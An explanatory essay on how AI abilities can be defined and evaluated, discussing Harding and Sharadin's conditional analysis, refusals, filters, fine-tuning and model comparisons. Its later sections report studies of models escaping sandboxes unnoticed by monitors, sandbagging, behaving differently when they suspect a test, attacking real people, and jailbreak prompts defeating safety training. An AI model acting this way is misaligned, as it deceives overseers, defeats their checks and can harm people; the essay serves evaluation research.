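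Which queries the model attempts also matters. If the model in the first example refused the 40 hardest queries, its 95% success rate would be weak evidence of how it would do on them. A report should therefore give the number of attempts and describe the queries the model did not attempt.

### Failures that look like non-attempts

Step 4 works well for refusals, which are usually easy to recognise. It can go wrong when the behavioural test has to separate failed attempts from outputs that weren't attempts.

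Suppose a model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable and is right 80% of the time (another invented figure). To check whether it was trying, the tester swaps each review for one of the opposite kind and keeps the output only if the verdict changes. The verdict changes if the model is right about both reviews or wrong about both. If its errors are independent, it is right about both in 64% of cases and wrong about both in 4%. The success rate among the remaining outputs is therefore 64/68, or about 94%, because the test has discarded most of the errors as non-attempts. If the tester requires the verdict to change for two such swaps, the success rate rises to about 98%.

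So the repaired condition can make a mediocre classifier look excellent. The problem is much smaller for addition, where a model can give many different wrong answers and will usually change its output even when it is mistaken. In tasks with few possible answers, it would be better to judge whether the model is trying from its whole set of outputs. If the tone of the reviews predicts the model's verdicts better than any rival explanation, the tester can count all the verdicts as attempts, including the wrong ones. Harding and Sharadin's definition permits this because it depends on the best explanation and not on the two-condition test, which they present as only one way to apply the definition.

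### The limits of behavioural evidence

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that no behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. In their example, if "genuine" understanding of language and sensitivity to which words tend to occur together always led to the same outputs, no change to the input would reveal which one a model had.

For some abilities, the tester has no irrelevant changes to make, so condition 2 can't be applied. In translation, for example, almost any change to the text changes what the model has to translate. It can also be unclear whether a change is large enough. A tester who rewords a question to rule out memorisation may not know how much rewording will stop the model from relying on the version it remembers.

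The same behaviour can also fit several explanations. Psychologists can assume a good deal about how human minds work, but evaluators can't make the same assumptions about language models. Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend humility and say that evaluators may have to look inside the model. For example, a researcher might look for an internal state that seems to represent one of the two numbers, alter it, and see whether the answer changes by the right amount.

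Researchers disagree about how much behaviour alone can show. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines a rule that some scientists recommend because people tend to see minds everywhere. The rule is that behaviour is not evidence of a cognitive capability unless some theoretical feature justifies the inference. Harding and Sharadin are more permissive. They treat behaviour under well-chosen changes as evidence, and call for internal evidence when behaviour doesn't settle the explanation. Their position seems reasonable for adding two-digit numbers, where the rival explanations are few and easy to test. It is harder to apply to deception or understanding, where it is unclear what the rival explanations are.

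### Abilities as dispositions and skills

In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer also borrow from the philosophy of human ability, but they start from dispositions. They distinguish a disposition's strength (how likely it is to appear in the right conditions) from its robustness (how wide a range of conditions will bring it out). A dog that always sits for its owner but never for anyone else has a strong but not robust disposition to sit on command.

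On Harding and Sharadin's definition, strength matters much more than robustness. A model that reliably adds when given one odd prompt counts as able to add, even if it fails with every other prompt. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model would want to know about both strength and robustness.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer also consider how a system acquires its dispositions. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, they hold that people gain abilities through practice and lose them through disuse, whereas a glass doesn't need practice to be fragile. They divide abilities into habits, which are fixed routines, and skills or "intelligent capacities", which a person keeps adapting to new circumstances. A chess program built from fixed rules will keep losing to the same strategy, so they class its powers with the fragility of glass. Systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards and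 penalties shape behaviour, have abilities closer to human ones. But these systems don't lose abilities through disuse, and engineers can copy everything a system has learned at once, so Kasirzadeh and McGeer call their abilities "blended".

Harding and Sharadin's definition ignores this history. On their definition, a rule-based program that adds correctly is able to add, however it came to do so. Kasirzadeh and McGeer also hold that a skill consists partly in continuing to learn. Harding and Sharadin count a model with new parameters as a new model, so on their account such a skill would belong to a series of models and not to any one of them. The accounts differ partly because Kasirzadeh and McGeer want to know whether an AI system could be responsible for what it does, and someone checking whether a model can add doesn't need to settle that question.

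### Doubts about conditional theories

Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, argue, without discussing AI models, that conditional theories of ability probably cannot succeed. They object that even the best recent versions take for granted that people are able to perform basic actions, and so assume part of what these theories are meant to explain. They accept this assumption in a theory of what ability sentences mean, but not in a theory of what abilities are.

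Harding and Sharadin partly answer this worry about circularity, because their definition replaces trying with a claim about explanation, which a tester can assess without first knowing what the model can do. They say they could, if necessary, adopt Mandelkern's repair for models that never try, but that would bring the worry back. The repair relies on the idea of a practically available action, and according to an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that idea is itself about ability. Harding and Sharadin propose to measure availability by the probability that the model performs the action. This avoids the circularity but makes a model's abilities depend partly on what it is likely to do.

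## What test results justify about dangerous abilities and model comparisons

On the conditional analysis, a model has an ability if there is at least one set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries, however badly it does in others. To show that it lacks the ability, a tester would have to know that no such set exists. The evaluation protocol covers only several sets, and there are far too many possible prompts to test every set. A tester who finds no such set therefore has evidence, but not proof, that the model lacks the ability.

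### Ruling out an ability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, reach a similar conclusion without using a definition of ability. They argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. With new supporting software from the research effort Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

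Barnett and Thiergart treat a success as conclusive proof of an ability, but Harding and Sharadin think it may be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin would also attribute the 71% to a new model if the supporting software was complex enough to amount to a change in architecture. A company worried about attacks on its software has little reason to care whether the model counts as new, since an attacker could build the same supporting software.

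When testing doesn't find an ability, that is some evidence that the model lacks it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the tester was to find the ability if the model had it. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 17% if the testing would reveal such an ability 80% of the time, but only to about 44% if it would reveal it 20% of the time. Evaluators rarely know this detection rate, and the GPT-4 Turbo result suggests that it can be low.

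To assess how people could misuse a model, evaluators only have to find the abilities that attackers could get out of it, not everything it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle if evaluators have advantages that attackers lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model (train it further) or access to a version without safety training. Those advantages mostly disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's parameters. The task is harder for systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no evaluator brought out.

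Evaluators can also run out of sufficiently hard tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not use these tasks to put an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. The model had occasionally misread subtle instructions and had made poor choices in an open-ended research task, and its results roughly fitted the trend from earlier models. This seems a reasonable way to conclude that a model lacks an ability, but it relies on background knowledge as much as on scores.

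### Filters and abilities in deployment

Developers use several methods to make dangerous abilities harder to use, and their effects differ under the conditional analysis. To distinguish two kinds of ability, Harding and Sharadin imagine a company's filter that catches every harmful text of a certain kind before users see it, though real filters aren't this good. The model keeps its generic ability to produce the text, because it would still succeed in other conditions, but it lacks the deployment-specific ability to produce the text in the setting where people use it.

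They compare this to a vase wrapped in thick bubble wrap, an example from Mandelkern and colleagues. A person still has the general ability to break the vase, but cannot break it while it is wrapped. Philosophers who treat abilities as dispositions would say the wrapping masks the ability.

To test a deployment-specific ability, the tester uses queries like those the model will receive, decides how much inaccuracy to allow, and holds fixed whatever users can't change. On a company's website, users can usually change only the prompt. In some customer-service systems, users choose from a menu of questions, so even the prompt stays fixed.

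A model can also have a deployment-specific ability without the generic one. If Kevin works for an auctioneer who shows him only vases he has seen before, he can detect forgeries in that job even though he lacks the generic ability. Similarly, a model that has memorised its answers may be adequate in a setting where no new questions come up.

A company can therefore truthfully say that its product cannot write malware even if the model inside it can. The filter gives the public some protection, but only as long as it stays in place.

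### Training a model not to try

Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the model itself. People compare pairs of the model's outputs, and developers use their preferences to train a second model that scores outputs. The developers then adjust the original model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Models trained this way produce hate speech in far fewer situations.

Harding and Sharadin think this training leaves most underlying abilities intact. It changes the parameters much less than earlier training does, and common methods penalise large departures from the original model's behaviour. Further training easily reverses its effects, sometimes by accident, and suitable prompts can get around it. On their account, the training changes the model's propensity to produce hate speech, so the model tries much less often but still succeeds when it does try. They recommend measuring and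 reporting propensity separately when the concern is how often a model will do something in practice.

If accidental successes are left aside, the two quantities combine as follows:

P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try)

Suppose training cuts the share of harmful requests that a model tries to fulfil from 80% to 1%, while its success rate when it tries stays at 90%. The share of harmful requests it fulfils falls from 72% to 0.9%. That is a large improvement, but a million such requests would still produce about 9,000 harmful outputs.

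A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, shows how much a model's success rate when it tries a task can differ from its success rate across all runs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) examines how well monitoring software catches misbehaving AI agents. In one experiment, models had to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, without alerting a monitor. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to escape the most weakly protected sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 16% better reflects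 what the model did in this test, but the 45% is better evidence of what it can do because it excludes refusals.

Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to explain why prompts differ in their effects. They suggest that putting solved examples before a question mainly gets a model to try the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. They also point to a 2023 study by Andy Zou and colleagues of prompts designed to defeat safety training. Zou and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the harmful task, but they did not define an attempt and said that telling one from a refusal might take human judgement. The behavioural test offers a more systematic way to tell them apart.

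Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which targets a model's ability rather than its willingness to use it. Suppose a company trains one version of a model with cyberattack material and another without it, and they score 90% and 80% respectively on a hacking test. The scores alone don't show whether the second version is less skilled or made fewer attempts. It fails twice as often, but with a score of 80% it would still count as able to hack by most standards of reliability.

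### Fine-tuning as indirect evidence

Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning produces a new model, because they see only a difference of degree between fine-tuning a model and training a new one starting from its parameters. A success after fine-tuning is therefore direct evidence only about the new model.

A fine-tuned model's test results can still be indirect evidence about the original model. If fine-tuning a model to do something takes very little computing power compared with its original training, the model probably had the ability already. Harding and Sharadin suggest that limited fine-tuning could replace a long search for the right prompt, and that the computing power needed might measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

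This inference is stronger for complex abilities than for simple ones. A short course of training is unlikely to teach a model organic chemistry from nothing, but it could easily teach it a password. For a developer deciding whether to publish a model's parameters, which model has the ability matters less than the resources the fine-tuning would take, because other people could fine-tune the published model too.

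### A model that never tries

Suppose preference training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to try to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin accept that people would then want to say the training had removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, and if so, their definition implies that the model still has the ability.

The objection comes from the debate about human ability. Harding and Sharadin trace it to Roderick Chisholm in 1964 and to Lehrer, who illustrates it with a man who has an aversion to red sweets. They also describe a dancer who gets so nervous when she tries to dance that she only flails about. Her case seems to fit the opposite problem, because she is able to dance but would fail if she tried.

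Harding and Sharadin doubt that the "if" sentence is clearly true or false in the perfect case, because they use "trying" in a minimal sense. If a repair is necessary, they would borrow the one from Mandelkern and colleagues. The model would then be able to produce hate speech only if some other action were practically available to it and trying that action would typically lead to hate speech. For example, a model that never tries to write hate speech might still write it when trying to continue a hateful passage.

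The repair gives a sensible result in the perfect case but creates a problem in ordinary ones. Because Harding and Sharadin measure availability by probability, training that makes harmful actions rarer also makes them less available. To maintain that such training leaves the ability intact, they would need to decide how improbable an action can be and still count as available.

A related problem arises if a model makes no attempts. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. On that reading, UNIFORM, the model that picks tokens at random, would have almost every ability, because it never tries and so never tries and fails. Likewise, telling a model to answer 57 to everything would make it able to translate Chinese. Harding and Sharadin clearly don't intend this. They warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts, but their definition doesn't set a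 minimum.

The simplest solution is to require a reasonable number of attempts in the conditions where the model is supposed to succeed. UNIFORM would then no longer count as having its spurious abilities, and the perfectly trained model would count as unable to produce hate speech. However, this requirement conflicts with treating success after a little fine-tuning as evidence that a model already had the ability. If a little fine-tuning made the perfectly trained model produce hate speech again, that would suggest it had the ability all along, even though no prompt could elicit an attempt.

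### Deliberate underperformance and test awareness

A tester using the behavioural test can also mistake deliberate failure for inability. Suppose a model always gives the correct sum plus one. It answers 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, and rewording the question makes no difference. Its outputs meet both conditions of the test, so the tester counts them as failed attempts and concludes that the model can't add. The tester can correct this by noticing that "the sum plus one" explains the answers better. A less regular set of errors would be much harder to tell from inability.

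Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. Because a model might sandbag, failing a test is even weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, but passing remains about as strong evidence that it has one. Barnett and Thiergart note that fine-tuning might expose a hidden ability if people can supply examples of good performance. They don't expect this to work for abilities beyond what people can do, such as finding unknown kinds of security flaw.

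Inferences about propensity face a similar difficulty. 凤凰网科技 reported that in another AISI test, the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Good behaviour in such a test is evidence of how the model behaves when it has considered that it might be in a test. To extend the result to ordinary use, evaluators must assume either that the model will also consider this possibility there or that considering it doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

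The 96% doesn't show that the suspicion changed anything. According to the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used a different measure and judged that awareness of being in a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

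Evidence about propensity is lopsided too, because a harmful attempt in a test shows more than the absence of one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, studied a case in which Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the test. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

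When evaluators can't be confident about a model's propensities, they may argue instead that it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of tests more common, than the company believes.

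A safety argument of this kind depends on claiming that a model lacks an ability, which is the claim that tests support least well. Each more capable model also needs a new argument. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which had more access to Anthropic's data, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

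### Comparing models fairly

Suppose Kevin and another expert, Elyna, can both detect forged Ming vases, but Elyna can do it only while humming show tunes. Testing both in silence would treat them identically but give a misleading comparison. Harding and Sharadin think the same is true of giving language models the same prompt, because models differ in architecture and training, and a prompt that suits one may hinder another. They argue that to compare competence and not just performance, the tester should find the conditions in which each model does best.

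HELM is a large evaluation framework that Percy Liang and colleagues published in 2022. It varies some background conditions across models and tasks but gives every model the same prompts, to avoid what they call "model-specific incantations". They acknowledge that other prompts would give better results and might change the ranking, but they regard prompts as part of user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that this confuses what a model can do with what its users can do.

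The choice can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A scores 60% with one prompt and 90% with another, while model B scores 75% and 80%. B wins with the first prompt, but A wins if each model gets its best prompt. B is the better choice for someone who will use only the first prompt. Harding and Sharadin can accept this as a comparison for a specific deployment, and HELM's method suits it well if its prompts resemble those people use. Harding and Sharadin's method is more appropriate for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker will look for the prompt that works.

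Testing each model under its best conditions lets a developer cheat by choosing a prompt that contains the answers. Harding and Sharadin exclude such prompts by counting only conditions in which the model tries to do the task. They admit that this takes work. If a company keeps its training data secret, for instance, testers have to check for memorised answers indirectly, as Kıcıman and colleagues did with the Tübingen pairs.

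Luck can also inflate an honest tester's results. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 80% will typically score within about four points of that. If a tester tries 20 equally good prompts and reports the best score, that score will average about 87%, assuming the results are independent. The developer who tries the most prompts therefore gains an advantage unrelated to the model's ability. Testers can largely avoid this by trying the same number of prompts on each model, choosing the best prompt on one set of questions, and scoring the model with that prompt on another set.

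### What users can do

Harding and Sharadin leave it to other work to explain when a model's abilities imply anything about its users' abilities. Neither kind of ability guarantees the other. A model may be unable to plan and carry out a cyberattack alone, yet supply the one step that a skilled attacker was missing. Another model may be able to carry out the whole attack, but only with a prompt that an inexperienced user wouldn't find.

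Policies on misuse are mostly about what people can do, so testing the model alone may not provide the relevant evidence. A more direct test would be to give comparable groups of people the same task with and without the model and compare how many succeed. The result would depend on who took part. If a group of students failed with the model, that would not show that an expert would fail too, because a model that doesn't help students might help an expert a great deal.
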